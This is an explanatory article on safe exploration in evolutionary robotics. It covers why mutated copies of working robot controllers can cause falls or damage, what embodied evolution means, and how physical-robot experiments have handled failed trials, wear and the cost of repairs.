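# Safe exploration in evolutionary robotics: why mutating a working controller can be unsafe, and how embodied evolution handles it

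## How robot controllers are evolved, and what safe exploration asks for

In evolutionary robotics, researchers improve a robot's controller, the program that turns its sensor readings into motor commands, by copying it with random changes, testing the copies and keeping the better ones. On a real machine, a changed copy can make the robot fall, hit something or burn out a motor. Nothing in the basic method prevents this, because copies of a safe controller may be unsafe, and a harmful copy is scored and discarded only after it has done the harm. Embodied evolution, in which a group of robots evolve their controllers while they work, spreads the bad trials over many machines but does not by itself stop them.

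Most robot controllers are not evolved. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now train most locomotion, navigation and whole-body controllers for legged robots primarily in simulation. It also reports that the usual method for locomotion is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller towards actions that earn reward. Evolution plays a larger role in designing robot bodies, often with a separate learning loop that fits a controller to each new body, as *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) describes.

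### The evolutionary loop

Take a small robot with two driven wheels and two distance sensors, one pointing ahead and to the left, the other ahead and to the right. Each sensor reads 0 when nothing is near and 1 when an obstacle is almost touching. The controller is about as simple as a neural network can be. Each wheel's speed is a constant plus a weighted sum of the left reading L and the right reading R:

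left wheel = a₁ + a₂L + a₃R

right wheel = b₁ + b₂L + b₃R

A speed of 1 is full speed forward and −1 is full speed back. The genome, which evolution copies and changes, is the list of six numbers (a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂, b₃). Real controllers usually have many more weights, but the encoding is often just as direct. *Evolutionary Robotics* (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016) describes network weights stored as a vector of real numbers.

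The genome (0.6, 0.4, −0.8, 0.6, −1.0, 0.2) gives the robot a working controller. In the open, both wheels turn at 0.6 and the robot drives straight. Near a wall on the left, the left wheel speeds up to 1.0 and the right wheel reverses at −0.4, so the robot swings away. Near a wall on the right, it swings left, and when it faces a wall, it turns on the spot.

Evolution normally starts from random genomes, most of them useless, and works towards something like this one. Each genome gets a trial. A review article, also called *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), breaks the trial into steps: translate the genome into a controller (or a body part), put the robot in its environment, let it act for a while, and compute a score, called the fitness, from what it did. For the wheeled robot, the fitness could be the metres driven in one minute, minus five for every collision. Selection takes the higher-scoring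 genomes as parents. Mutation adds random amounts to some of the numbers in the copied genomes, and many algorithms also mix the genomes of two parents. The offspring then get their own trials, and the cycle repeats until a score is good enough or the trials run out.

Now suppose a mutation changes one number in the working genome, a₃, from −0.8 to 0. The offspring drives exactly as its parent did in the open, and it still turns away from walls on the left and dead ahead. But beside a wall on the right, its wheels run at 0.6 and 0.8, so it turns left too gently to avoid the wall and hits it at slightly more than cruising speed. Parent and offspring would get the same score in a trial in an arena with no wall on that side.

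### Where the trials happen

That collision can damage a physical robot, but in simulation it only uses some computing time. Most evolution runs in simulation because, as Silva and colleagues explain, simulated trials usually take less time and avoid wear, potential damage and sensors that drift out of calibration. The drawback is the reality gap, the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and on the robot. Evolution makes this gap worse than a neutral modelling error would, because selection favours any genome that scores well, even if it does so only because of a quirk of the simulator.

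A compromise is to evolve in simulation and then refine on the robot. Silva and colleagues trace this approach to Nolfi and co-workers, who proposed in 1994 that evolution continue on hardware for a few generations whenever a transferred controller did worse than expected. This reduces the number of physical trials, but the remaining ones can still be unsafe. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a robot that learned to walk in simulation and loses some of its skill in the transfer. The mutations that might restore its walk might also make it fall and harm itself.

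The remaining option is to run every trial on real robots from the start, as the field's early work did. In 1992 Lewis and colleagues evolved controllers for a six-legged robot by downloading each one to the machine and having a human observer score it. Floreano and Mondada evolved navigation and homing on the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, in runs of up to ten days, while a workstation ran the evolutionary algorithm. Such experiments have no reality gap as long as the robot later works in the same conditions. But nothing filters the controllers before they reach the hardware, so if the first generation is random, the robot runs random controllers.

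### What counts as embodied evolution

Researchers disagree about whether the Khepera experiments are embodied evolution. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, reserved the term for a population of real robots that carry out evaluation, selection and reproduction among themselves, with no central computer. They expressly excluded work on one robot or a handful and work in which a central program holds the genomes, and both exclusions apply to the Khepera experiments.

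Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, kept the core of this and relaxed the head count to two or more robots. Their definition has the following parts:

- **Decentralised:** no central authority picks parents or decides which controller to replace. The robots do this themselves, from information available locally.
- **On-line:** controllers change while the robots go about their work, and go on changing after deployment.
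- **Parallel:** the robots act and evolve at the same time in the same environment, and meet often to exchange genomes.

Lehman cites Watson and colleagues for the term "embodied evolution" but uses it much more loosely, for any evolution that takes place in the real world from the start. His usage includes the Khepera work.

Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of Things*, instead call evolution truly embodied only when the evolving things are physical objects, so that reproduction makes new objects and selection eliminates old ones. They call robots that swap controllers among existing bodies only "weakly embodied", because birth and death take place inside the robots' processors. They find it ironic that the phrase "embodied evolution" was first used for this weak case. In a later version of the argument, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*,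 add that embodiment does not strictly require distributed control, which Watson and colleagues had treated as central.

The disagreement affects how offspring can be checked. A researcher with a workstation can inspect an offspring, or test it in a simulator, before it runs on a robot. Under the definition of Bredeche and colleagues, a robot produces a new controller and switches to it in the middle of its job, so the controller is tested while the robot works, and any check has to run on the robots themselves. From here on, "embodied evolution" has this narrower meaning, and "evolution on real robots" covers all evolution that runs on hardware.

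### Safe exploration

Every learning system has to try things whose results it cannot foresee, and this can be dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. It describes the problem as ensuring that exploratory actions do not have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Its running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

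Lehman extended the problem to evolution, where the aim is to explore new solutions "without ever (or only very rarely) taking catastrophic actions". Catastrophic actions are those that harm people, valuable things nearby or expensive equipment, including the robot. This standard is stricter than that of Amodei and colleagues, who weigh harm against the value of exploration. It is also easier to apply to a robot, because it only requires counting catastrophes, and nobody knows before a trial how much they will learn from it.

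Exploratory changes also last longer in evolution than in many forms of reinforcement learning. A learner that explores with occasional random actions may return to a sensible action at the next step, whereas a mutation changes the controller itself, which then runs the robot for the whole trial. Amodei and colleagues warn that exploring with a coherent policy over a longer period could do more harm than random actions, and a mutated controller fits that description fairly well.

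A better fitness function would not by itself make exploration safe, as the vase example shows. In its original form, from Amodei and colleagues, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The objective is at fault here, and the obvious fix is to add a penalty for breaking vases. Lehman supposes that the designer has done this perfectly. Even then, the robot "still needs to experience that penalty during training" to learn to avoid it.

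A fitness function can score behavior only after a trial, so its penalty for breaking a vase applies only after the vase is broken. Mutation produces an offspring, the offspring runs and breaks the vase, the fitness function subtracts the penalty, and selection drops the genome. But a later mutation of a careful parent can break another vase, because fitness is typically a single number for the whole trial and a basic evolutionary algorithm keeps no record of which change sent the robot into the first one. Lehman makes the general point that when a controller behaves safely, there is no guarantee that an arbitrary mutation of it will too.

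Avoiding even the first broken vase therefore requires knowledge that the score doesn't provide. In Lehman's view, that knowledge could come from a model of the world accurate enough to recognise catastrophes, labelled examples of everything unsafe in the domain, or an overseer who blocks unsafe actions while the robot learns. All three require either a lot of expertise beforehand or a person on hand, and he suspects that the problem may be impossible to solve without some human oversight.

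### Degraded and damaging offspring

Lehman writes that in some robotics domains most mutations produce "degenerate (possibly damaging)" behaviour. Offspring are degraded if they do the task much worse than their parent, whether or not they cause harm, and damaging if they harm the robot, its surroundings or people during their trial.

An offspring that stands still for a minute is degraded but harmless, while one that topples a heavy walking robot is both degraded and damaging. An offspring that walks faster than its parent but overheats a motor is damaging without being degraded, so selection will favor it until the motor fails.

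Counting the mutants that lost most of their fitness can therefore overstate the danger, since many failures do little harm. It can also miss dangerous mutants that score well, such as the fast walker with the hot motor. Much of the danger depends on the robot's body and setting. The wheeled robot with the altered a₃ bumps a wall and loses five points, but the same six numbers could do far more harm in a vehicle that weighs as much as a car, or beside a staircase.

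### The problem in symbols

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, give the problem a formal statement:

maximise y(x) = f(x) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²) and x ∈ D ⊂ ℝᵈ

subject to y(x) ≥ h

Here x is a candidate solution, which in robotics is a genome of d numbers, and D is the range of values it may take. The function f is the true fitness, which the searcher can learn about only by running trials. The term ε accounts for random noise, since two trials of the same controller rarely give the same score. The threshold h is the lowest safe score. The problem is hard because the constraint applies to every x the search tries, not only the one it returns.

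The search also has a safety budget, which is the number of unsafe trials it may make. The budget is zero when no unsafe trial is tolerable, as in the experiments Kim and colleagues cite on electrical stimulation for rats with spinal injuries. It is a small whole number when the laboratory has a few spare machines. The search ends when it uses up either this budget or its total allowance of trials. It starts from safe seeds, which are solutions the experimenter already knows to be safe. For the wheeled robot, the working genome would be one.

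In optimisation with an ordinary constraint, a search can propose any number of infeasible designs without damaging the equipment, and each one is simply penalised or discarded. Kim and colleagues point out that with a safety constraint, one may reasonably prefer an algorithm that finds a worse solution but makes fewer unsafe trials.

Noise makes this harder still. Suppose a controller has a true fitness of 6, the threshold is 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. About one trial in six will fall below the threshold, although the controller is acceptable on average.

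Kim and colleagues use the same quantity y to measure both fitness and safety, which they say is for simplicity. For robots, this treats every score below h as an accident and every score above h as harmless, so the fast walker with the overheating motor counts as safe. They allow for more elaborate versions with separate safety functions. A robot would need one, with a constraint such as s(x) ≥ h, where s is the smallest clearance from a wall or the margin left before a motor overheats.

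A budget of zero accidents is hard to meet over many trials. If each offspring has the same independent chance p of being unsafe, the chance of completing n trials without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 per cent, this chance is about 37 per cent for 100 trials and under 1 per cent for 500.

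## Why a mutated copy of a working controller often fails

The chance p that an offspring is unsafe depends on how random changes to the weights in its genome affect the robot's behaviour. Some weights can change a lot with no visible effect, while a slight change in others makes the robot fall over.

### From weights to motor commands

Even in the wheeled robot's six-number controller, the effect of a mutation of a given size depends on which weight it changes and what the robot then senses. Adding 0.1 to a₁ speeds up the left wheel by 0.1 all the time, so the robot can no longer drive straight. Adding 0.1 to a₂ speeds up the wheel by 0.1 × L, which is zero in the open and close to 0.1 when the robot is almost touching a wall on its left.

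For small changes in a network with d weights, the shift in one motor command is roughly

shift ≈ s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + … + s_dδ_d

Here δᵢ is the random amount added to weight i, and sᵢ is that weight's sensitivity, meaning how much the command changes per unit change in the weight. If each δᵢ is independent noise with standard deviation σ, the shift has a standard deviation of σ√(s₁² + … + s_d²). Suppose 99 weights have a sensitivity of 0.1 and one has a sensitivity of 10. With σ = 0.01, the typical shift is about 0.1, and nearly all of it comes from the one sensitive weight. Making σ ten times smaller would limit that weight's effect, but the other 99 would hardly change, leaving little variation for evolution to work with. Some mutation operators avoid this by adding less noise to sensitive weights.

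*Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explains that deep networks make these differences larger. A weight in the last layer affects a single motor command, but a weight in the first layer affects a unit that feeds many units in the next layer, which feed many more, so changing it can affect every motor. The effect may grow or shrink between layers depending on the other weights, so the same mutation can be harmless in one network and ruinous in another.

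Recurrent networks, which feed some of their outputs back in at the next time step, can amplify the effect of a mutation in another way. If a unit adds its input x to w times its own previous value, then with a steady input it settles at x/(1 − w). That is 20x when w is 0.95 and 100x when w is 0.99, so a mutation of 0.04 makes the output five times larger. At w = 0.5, the same mutation moves the output only from 2x to about 2.2x. If w goes above 1, the value grows until it hits the unit's limit and stays there.

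### How the disturbance grows with the network

A mutation that adds noise with standard deviation σ to all d weights moves the genome by about σ√d. With σ = 0.01, that distance is 0.1 for 100 weights and 10 for a million. Each weight still changes by only about 0.01, but the changes add up in units with many inputs. If every input has size 1, the noise reaching a unit has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 100 inputs and 1 with 10,000, which is as large as any single input.

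For most of the history of evolved neural networks, the damage caused by random mutations hardly mattered, because the networks had tens or hundreds of weights. Lehman and colleagues write that in networks with thousands or millions of weights, a random perturbation "will likely break existing functionality". Changing only a few weights per generation avoids this, but tuning them all then takes many generations, and each generation requires more trials on a real robot.

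However, the distance σ√d measures the change in the genome, not the change in behaviour. If each weight in a larger network has a small enough effect on the outputs, a long step in weight space can leave those outputs nearly unchanged.

### From motor commands to a fall

A controller works in a loop with the world. Each command changes what the robot senses next, which changes the next command. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Two runs that differ slightly at first can end up far apart, because the loop lets the differences accumulate.

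Much depends on the body. A wheeled robot that drifts to one side is still upright, and its sensors usually give it another chance to turn away from the wall. A two-legged robot is unstable from the start. As a crude model, treat it as a pole with its mass one metre above the ground. For small angles, its lean θ obeys

θ″ = (g/l − k)θ

where θ″ is the acceleration of the lean, g/l is gravity divided by height (about 9.8 here), and k is how strongly the controller pushes back. With k = 0, a lean of half a degree reaches ten degrees in about 1.2 seconds. To stay up, the robot needs k above 9.8, along with some damping that the model leaves out.

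If the parent has k = 12, an offspring with k 10 per cent lower (10.8) still stands, but one with k 20 per cent lower (9.6) falls. The threshold for falling is somewhere between these values. Fitness may hardly change as k approaches it, so a high score is no evidence that the parent is far from the threshold.

### Why the reality gap narrows the margin

In Lehman's example, a simulated walker loses some of its skill on the real robot. That loss matters for the walker itself, but it can matter much more for its offspring.

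If the real motors deliver 12 per cent less torque than the simulated ones, the effective k of the controller with k = 12 drops to about 10.6. The robot still stands, perhaps a bit less steadily. But if mutation changes k by a random percentage with a standard deviation of 10, about 3 per cent of the offspring fall in simulation and about 24 per cent fall on the robot. A loss of torque that barely affects the parent therefore makes its offspring about seven times as likely to fall.

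The figures come from a toy model. Transfer to the robot could also widen the margin, if the real motors were stronger than the simulated ones. But evolution has fitted the controller to the simulator, including its quirks, so the margin seems more likely to shrink. A mutation size that was safe in simulation may therefore be too large on the robot.

### Measurements of fragility

In *Improving Evolvability Through Novelty Search And Self-Adaptation*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied evolvability, a genome's capacity to produce useful variation, in simulated maze navigation and two-legged walking. In the maze, novelty search, which rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before, found more evolvable genomes than selection for fitness did. It had no such advantage in the walking task, and Lehman and Stanley attribute this to the fragility of delicately balanced gaits.

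They then let the genomes influence their own mutation, which is called self-adaptation. This raised evolvability under novelty search but lowered it under selection for fitness. One plausible reason is that a genome can become robust trivially, by encoding mutations so small that they change nothing. Its offspring would then be about as safe as their parent, but no better.

A thesis at the University of Central Florida, *A step toward evolving biped walking behavior through indirect encoding*, found similar brittleness with an indirect encoding, in which a compact genome generates a larger network. Evolution produced a stable two-legged gait in simulation, but small mutations broke the network that controlled it. A compact genome therefore does not by itself protect a controller from harmful mutations.

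The most careful measurement comes from Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk, using a network with two hidden layers and about 167,000 weights, and compared controllers from three methods:

- **An evolution strategy** makes many noisy copies of one parent, tries them all, and moves the parent towards the copies that did well. The noise had σ = 0.02.
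- **A genetic algorithm** kept the best 5 per cent of a population of 12,501 and mutated them with σ = 0.00224.
- **TRPO**, a reinforcement learning method, follows an estimated gradient of the reward and never adds random noise to the weights.

All the controllers scored about 6,000, which counts as a competent gait in this task. For each method, the researchers took ten independently trained controllers, made 1,000 perturbed copies of each and ran every copy 100 times. Their robustness score is the median copy's performance divided by the original's, so 0.5 means the median copy did half as well.

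With noise of σ = 0.02, the evolution strategy's controllers kept significantly more of their performance than those of the other two methods (p < 0.01). The genetic algorithm's controllers kept the least, even when they received only the smaller noise they had evolved with, so a thousand generations of mutation had not made them robust. Larger mutations made the genetic algorithm unstable because too few offspring worked as well as their parents.

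The three methods found weights for the same network that performed about equally well but differed in how well they withstood mutation, so fragility does not depend only on the task or the network's size. The robustness score is a limited measure of safety, however, because it records lost performance in a simulator, where the robot cannot be damaged. A copy that walks at half speed may score the same as one that falls halfway through. The score is also a median, so it ignores the worst copies. A controller could keep 95 per cent of its performance in the median copy even if one copy in ten makes the robot fall.

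### Why averaging over copies favours robust controllers

Ordinary optimisation looks for weights θ with a high fitness f(θ). An evolution strategy looks instead for a high average over the noisy copies:

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)], with ε ~ N(0, I)

Here ε is a list of independent random numbers, one for each weight. A controller with a single weight might have two good settings, A and B. Suppose its fitness is 10 within 0.01 of A, 7 within 0.05 of B, and zero everywhere else. A method that keeps the best single controller picks A. With σ = 0.02, only 38 per cent of the copies of A land inside its narrow peak, so their average fitness is 3.8. Nearly 99 per cent of the copies of B stay inside its wider peak, for an average of 6.9, so the evolution strategy favours B. If σ shrinks to 0.002, practically every copy stays on its peak, and the evolution strategy favours A instead.

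This preference exists because σ is fixed, so the strategy cannot reduce its noise to fit a narrow peak and has to find a wide one. A genetic algorithm's objective has no such term, so it can keep a fragile parent as long as a few of the offspring score well, although populations can favour robustness indirectly.

Averaging can also fail, as Lehman and colleagues show in a two-variable test landscape where a ring of high fitness surrounds a hole. With wide noise, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole. The parent there had the lowest fitness of all, even though many of its copies landed on the ring and did well. Because good offspring do not guarantee a good parent, anyone who deploys the parent from such a search should test it first.

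### Evidence from very large networks

Random changes to a great many weights do not always break a network, since evolution strategies can train language models with billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models with about half a billion to 8 billion weights by adding noise to every weight. They used only 30 noisy copies per round, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights at most. One test was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Evolution strategies raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent correct, while the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods raised it to 55.1 per cent.

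Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that, with σ = 0.001, many perturbed copies of a large pretrained model did better than the original on a given task, and on some tasks most did. The share of better copies rose with model size. Small models gained little, and randomly perturbing an untrained network achieved almost nothing. Copies that improved on one task tended to get worse at others.

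Some of that improvement may have little to do with better weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added a fixed random bias to the model's output scores without changing its weights. After they selected the best variants and let them vote, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent. The same procedure with noise in all the weights reached 74.7 per cent. Whether or not the weights improved, the perturbed models still worked. For 7 billion weights and σ = 0.001, the noise has a length of about 84, eight times that of the million-weight example above.

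In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that a model lost that tolerance as it got better at its task. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown for 500 rounds each. At intervals they made 300 perturbed copies at each of nine noise sizes and scored them on 800 problems. Before training, the noise hardly changed the average score. After 100 rounds, more noise consistently meant a lower score. After 500, the Sudoku copies with the usual σ = 0.001 scored several standard deviations below their parent.

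For long stretches of training, all 30 copies were worse than the parent, but the parent kept improving. This is partly because all noise vectors have almost the same length in so many dimensions. Distance from the parent therefore lowers every copy's score by nearly the same amount, and the remaining differences in score show which directions are better. The parent then moves by a weighted average of the 30 noise vectors, in which much of the noise cancels. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, this step is about one eleventh of the distance to any one copy. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, as in their mathematical model, the penalty for the step is about 1/120 of the penalty for a copy, small enough to be outweighed by the gain from moving in a better direction.

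*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" at this scale because a random vector in billions of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any useful direction. The geometry is right. In the model of Dailey and colleagues, with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the useless part of each step is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. But the language models improved anyway, so most of the useless movement must do little harm.

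These results show that having many weights does not by itself make a network fragile, since sensitivity and the shape of the fitness landscape matter more. But they do not show that mutating a robot's controller is safe. Typical evolved controllers are small and specialised in one task, so they are more like the small models that gained little from noise, or the Sudoku model late in its training, than like a large general model. Unlike a wrong Sudoku answer, which has no effect on the next puzzle, a stumble also changes everything the robot does afterwards.

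The paradox should worry anyone who wants to run an evolution strategy on hardware, where each trial runs a mutated copy on the robot. A learning curve could climb steadily without showing that thousands of trials had all gone worse than the parent's would have.

Vision-language-action models are the robot controllers most similar to these language models. Yao and colleagues perturbed their model's planned movements rather than its weights, partly because a deep network may amplify small weight changes into infeasible or unsafe motions. This reason is plausible, but they did not test it.

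### How small risks add up

If a fraction p of offspring are damaging, the chance of completing n trials without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2 per cent, the chance of at least one damaging trial in 100 is about 87 per cent, and it passes 50 per cent at trial 35. To keep the chance below 10 per cent over 100 trials, p would have to be about 0.1 per cent. Evolution often needs far more than 100 trials. The evolution strategy in the humanoid study used a million simulated runs to reach a competent gait, and the genetic algorithm used more than 62 million. At 2 per cent, a million trials would include about 20,000 damaging ones.

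A low p is also hard to confirm. To be 95 per cent sure that p is below 0.1 per cent, researchers need about 3,000 trials in a row without an accident, and each trial risks causing one.

The calculation assumes that offspring are independent, but offspring of the same parent are not really so, because they all inherit its margin or its lack of one. Suppose half of all parents are robust and never produce damaging offspring, while the other half produce them 4 per cent of the time. The average is still 2 per cent. But if all 100 trials use offspring of a single parent, the chance of any damage falls to about 49 per cent, and all the accidents occur in the runs whose parent is not robust. An early accident is then a reason to suspect the parent as well as the offspring.

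The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration, because the fragility studies measured lost performance, not damage. Reports from real robots provide little information about damage because, as Lehman notes, researchers are unlikely to think it worth publishing.

### Controllers that go on learning

Lehman describes a second way a controller can cause harm, which arises when it learns from experience while it runs instead of staying fixed during its trial. For example, evolution might produce a robot that explores any building it is placed in to find a goal. In a new building, its way of exploring could lead it to damage itself, even without further mutation.

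Mutating such a controller can change how the robot learns as well as its initial behavior. For example, the wheeled robot could have a seventh number, a learning rate, and a rule that weakens its reaction to walls on the right by that amount for every minute it spends in the open. The rule might help in an empty hall, where false sensor readings cause needless swerves. With a rate of 0.01 per minute, a₃ drifts from −0.8 to 0 after 80 minutes in the open, and the robot then hits walls on its right, just like the mutant with a₃ = 0. If a mutation raises the rate to 0.1, the robot starts hitting those walls after only eight minutes in the open.

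In a one-minute trial, parent and offspring would behave almost identically, and both would pass. The risk from a controller that learns therefore depends on how long it runs and what it encounters, so the number of trials no longer measures that risk.

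## What bad trials cost on real robots

Published experiments on physical robots describe many falls and overloaded motors but very few broken machines. Researchers have mostly used small robots in places where a fall does little harm, and they rarely publish accounts of damage. The problems they report are mostly lost time and extra labour, along with unreliable scores when motors overheat.

### Experiments on physical robots

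A bad trial does little harm to a small wheeled robot such as the Khepera. Floreano and Mondada ran their experiments on it without human intervention. A poor controller might leave the robot pressed against a wall or driving in circles, but it stays upright and the next controller can take over from there.

Legged robots can fall over during a trial. In *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots*, Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005) evolved gaits on two of Sony's four-legged entertainment robots, a prototype and the ERS-110, which was the first AIBO sold to consumers. Each controller had three seven-second trials in a walled pen. The robot measured its own speed and direction, detected falls with accelerometers and got up using a hand-coded routine. Sony used one of the evolved gaits in the consumer AIBO.

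Before evolution began, Hornby and colleagues collected 30 random controllers for each gait that did not make the prototype fall. For a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, none of the first 30 made it fall. For a pace, in which the two legs on the same side move together, they had to try 84 on the same robot, and 54 of them (64 per cent) made it fall. They mention no breakage.

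On other robots the motors are the weak point. QuadraTot, a partly 3D-printed quadruped, has nine servos, which are motors that turn a joint to a commanded angle. Each servo shuts itself off when its current, temperature or torque gets too high. Yosinski and co-workers evolved gaits directly on this robot in 2011. *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding* (Lee, Yosinski and colleagues, 2013) reports that the evolved gaits demanded so much torque that the servos shut down often and unpredictably. *Learning Fast Quadruped Robot Gaits with the RL PoWER Spline Parameterization* (Shen, Yosinski and colleagues, 2012) describes using reinforcement learning on the same robot. It reports that extremely violent gaits tend to overload the servos or flip the robot over, so the researchers blocked the combinations of leg angles that produced such gaits.

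A larger quadruped needed more help from people. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, used a 5.5-kilogram robot that can change the length of its legs. It stands tall on a narrow base, so it falls easily. The researchers capped its theoretical speed at 10 metres per minute because the robot might damage itself trying to go faster. Someone still had to step in every one to five minutes, when the robot had fallen or come too close to the edge of the test area, but the paper reports no breakage.

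Some laboratories have automated this work. *A platform for the direct hardware evolution of quadcopter controllers* (Howard and Merz, 2015) describes a rig that can run experiments back to back for over 24 hours without human intervention. In *Evolutionary approaches for legged robot control*, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a fully automated test bed for six-legged robots. *Automating the Incremental Evolution of Controllers for Physical Robots* (2017) reports a system that evolved controllers for several obstacle-avoidance tasks, also without human intervention. Automation moves the labour to the start of the project, since someone has to design and build the rig. Lehman observes that experimenters usually engineer such protection separately for each robot or task.

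The legged robots spent surprisingly little time walking, as the trial counts and lengths show:

| Experiment | Trials per run | Walking time per trial | Walking time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERS-110 (Hornby and colleagues) | up to 1,500 | 7 seconds | up to 2 hours 55 minutes |
| QuadraTot, 2011 (described by Lee and colleagues) | 180 | 12 seconds | 36 minutes |
| QuadraTot, reinforcement learning (Shen and colleagues) | 300 | 12 seconds | 1 hour |
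| Quadruped with adjustable legs (Nygaard and colleagues) | 64 | up to 30 seconds | up to 32 minutes |

Each of these runs included less than three hours of walking, so they provide little evidence of how much a robot would wear if it kept evolving for months while it worked.

### Damage, labour and time

When a robot suddenly breaks, the experiment stops until someone repairs it. If it can't be repaired, fewer robots are left for later trials. Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* that a robot can become inoperable even without a fall, by overloading its own power system. They were evolving bodies as well as controllers, and overloads are harder to avoid when each new body may draw a different amount of power.

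Heat and wear both weaken a motor. Resting the robot between trials lets a hot motor cool and recover, but it makes the experiment longer. Rest does not repair worn gears, so wear accumulates over the trials.

Bad trials can take up a lot of a person's time even when nothing breaks. Nygaard and colleagues ran 192 trials at each of two motor voltages, and each trial took up to a minute, including the time to adjust the legs, for a total of at most 3.2 hours per voltage. With an interruption every one to five minutes, someone would have to step in about 40 to 190 times in that period. Each interruption may be brief, but the person can't leave the room. This is why the AIBO's routine for getting up was valuable, even though it didn't change how often the robot fell.

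Time limits how far evolution can get on a real robot. Lee and colleagues evolved QuadraTot gaits in simulation with 40,000 trials per run, compared with 180 in the 2011 hardware experiment. At 12 seconds each, 40,000 trials would take more than five and a half days of nonstop walking, not counting resets, cooling or repairs.

These experiments posed little risk to people or property because the robots were light and worked in enclosed or supervised areas. The risk would be much greater in a home or on a road, where a bad trial could injure someone who had not agreed to take part.

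### A budget for one run

One run of the ERS-110 experiment tested 500 controllers in about 25 hours, or about three minutes per controller. The robot walked with the controller under test for at most 21 seconds of that time. It spent the rest turning to face its target, measuring distances, getting into position and recovering from falls.

If 10 per cent of the controllers made the robot fall, the run would include 50 falls. If each reset took a person two minutes, the resets would take 100 minutes in total, but that person would have to be available for all 25 hours.

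Suppose that one fall in 100 breaks a part, and that replacing the part takes four hours. A run with 50 falls would then average 0.5 breakages and two hours of repairs, with about a 39 per cent chance of at least one breakage. Hornby and colleagues carried out six runs to compare two floor surfaces. At the same assumed rates, six runs would bring 300 falls and a 95 per cent chance of at least one breakage.

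The rates of falling and breakage here are invented, but the example shows that how much a breakage matters depends on how long the repair takes. Two extra hours matter little in a 25-hour run. If the broken part instead takes six weeks to arrive, the expected delay is three weeks per run, and avoiding damage matters more than saving trials.

The budget also shows why methods that need very many trials stay in simulation. The evolution strategy that trained the simulated humanoid used a million runs. At three minutes each, that many runs would take one real robot 5.7 years, even if it never broke.

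### How wear corrupts the search

Selection compares scores from trials that took place at different times. The comparison is fair only if the robot has not changed in between.

Nygaard and colleagues tested how weaker motors affect a robot's scores by lowering the supply voltage from 14.8 to 12 volts, which reduced the motors' torque and speed by about 20 per cent. They note that a draining battery, hot motors or worn gears can have similar effects. They ran five evolved gaits ten times each at both voltages. The slowest gait lost 2 per cent of its speed at the lower voltage, while the fastest lost 38 per cent, apparently because unstable gaits stumbled or missed steps.

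Two of the five gaits show how this could mislead selection. At full voltage, gait A covered 5.54 metres per minute and gait B covered 7.15. At the lower voltage, A covered 4.54 and B covered 4.60. If A runs while the robot is fresh and B runs after the motors have weakened, A scores 5.54 and B scores 4.60, so selection keeps the slower gait. If both run on the weakened robot, their scores differ by only 0.06, far less than the ordinary variation between repeated trials (about 0.25), so selection chooses between them almost at random.

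Which score is wrong depends on why the robot slowed down. If the gears have worn permanently, B's 4.60 is accurate for the robot as it is now, and A's old 5.54 is too high. If the motors are only hot, B's score is too low, because B will be faster once they cool.

A safe parent controller can also become unsafe if the robot weakens. In the pole model of a two-legged robot, a 20 per cent loss of torque makes it fall even with the unmutated k = 12 parent.

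The voltage test shows what wear could do but doesn't measure how much wear occurred. When Nygaard and colleagues repeated the five gaits at full voltage on a different day, the average speeds were within about 3 per cent of the original scores, so their robot had evidently changed little over a short experiment.

On QuadraTot the scores were much less reliable, because servos shut down in some trials but not others. Violent gaits also disrupted measurement, because the overhead sensor lost sight of the light on the robot's back. Shen and colleagues replaced the single light with a cluster of three that was visible from more angles.

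Lee and colleagues tried to find out how much this noise had limited the gaits evolved in the 2011 experiment. They ran their simulated evolution again with only 180 trials per run, as on the hardware. The best gaits averaged 7.9 centimetres per second, compared with 25.4 after 40,000 trials, and were not significantly faster than the gaits evolved on the robot. They concluded that the shortage of trials was the main reason the robot's gaits were slow, and that noise might have had a small effect. This is plausible, but the hardware experiment had only three runs with this method, too few to rule out a moderate effect of noise.

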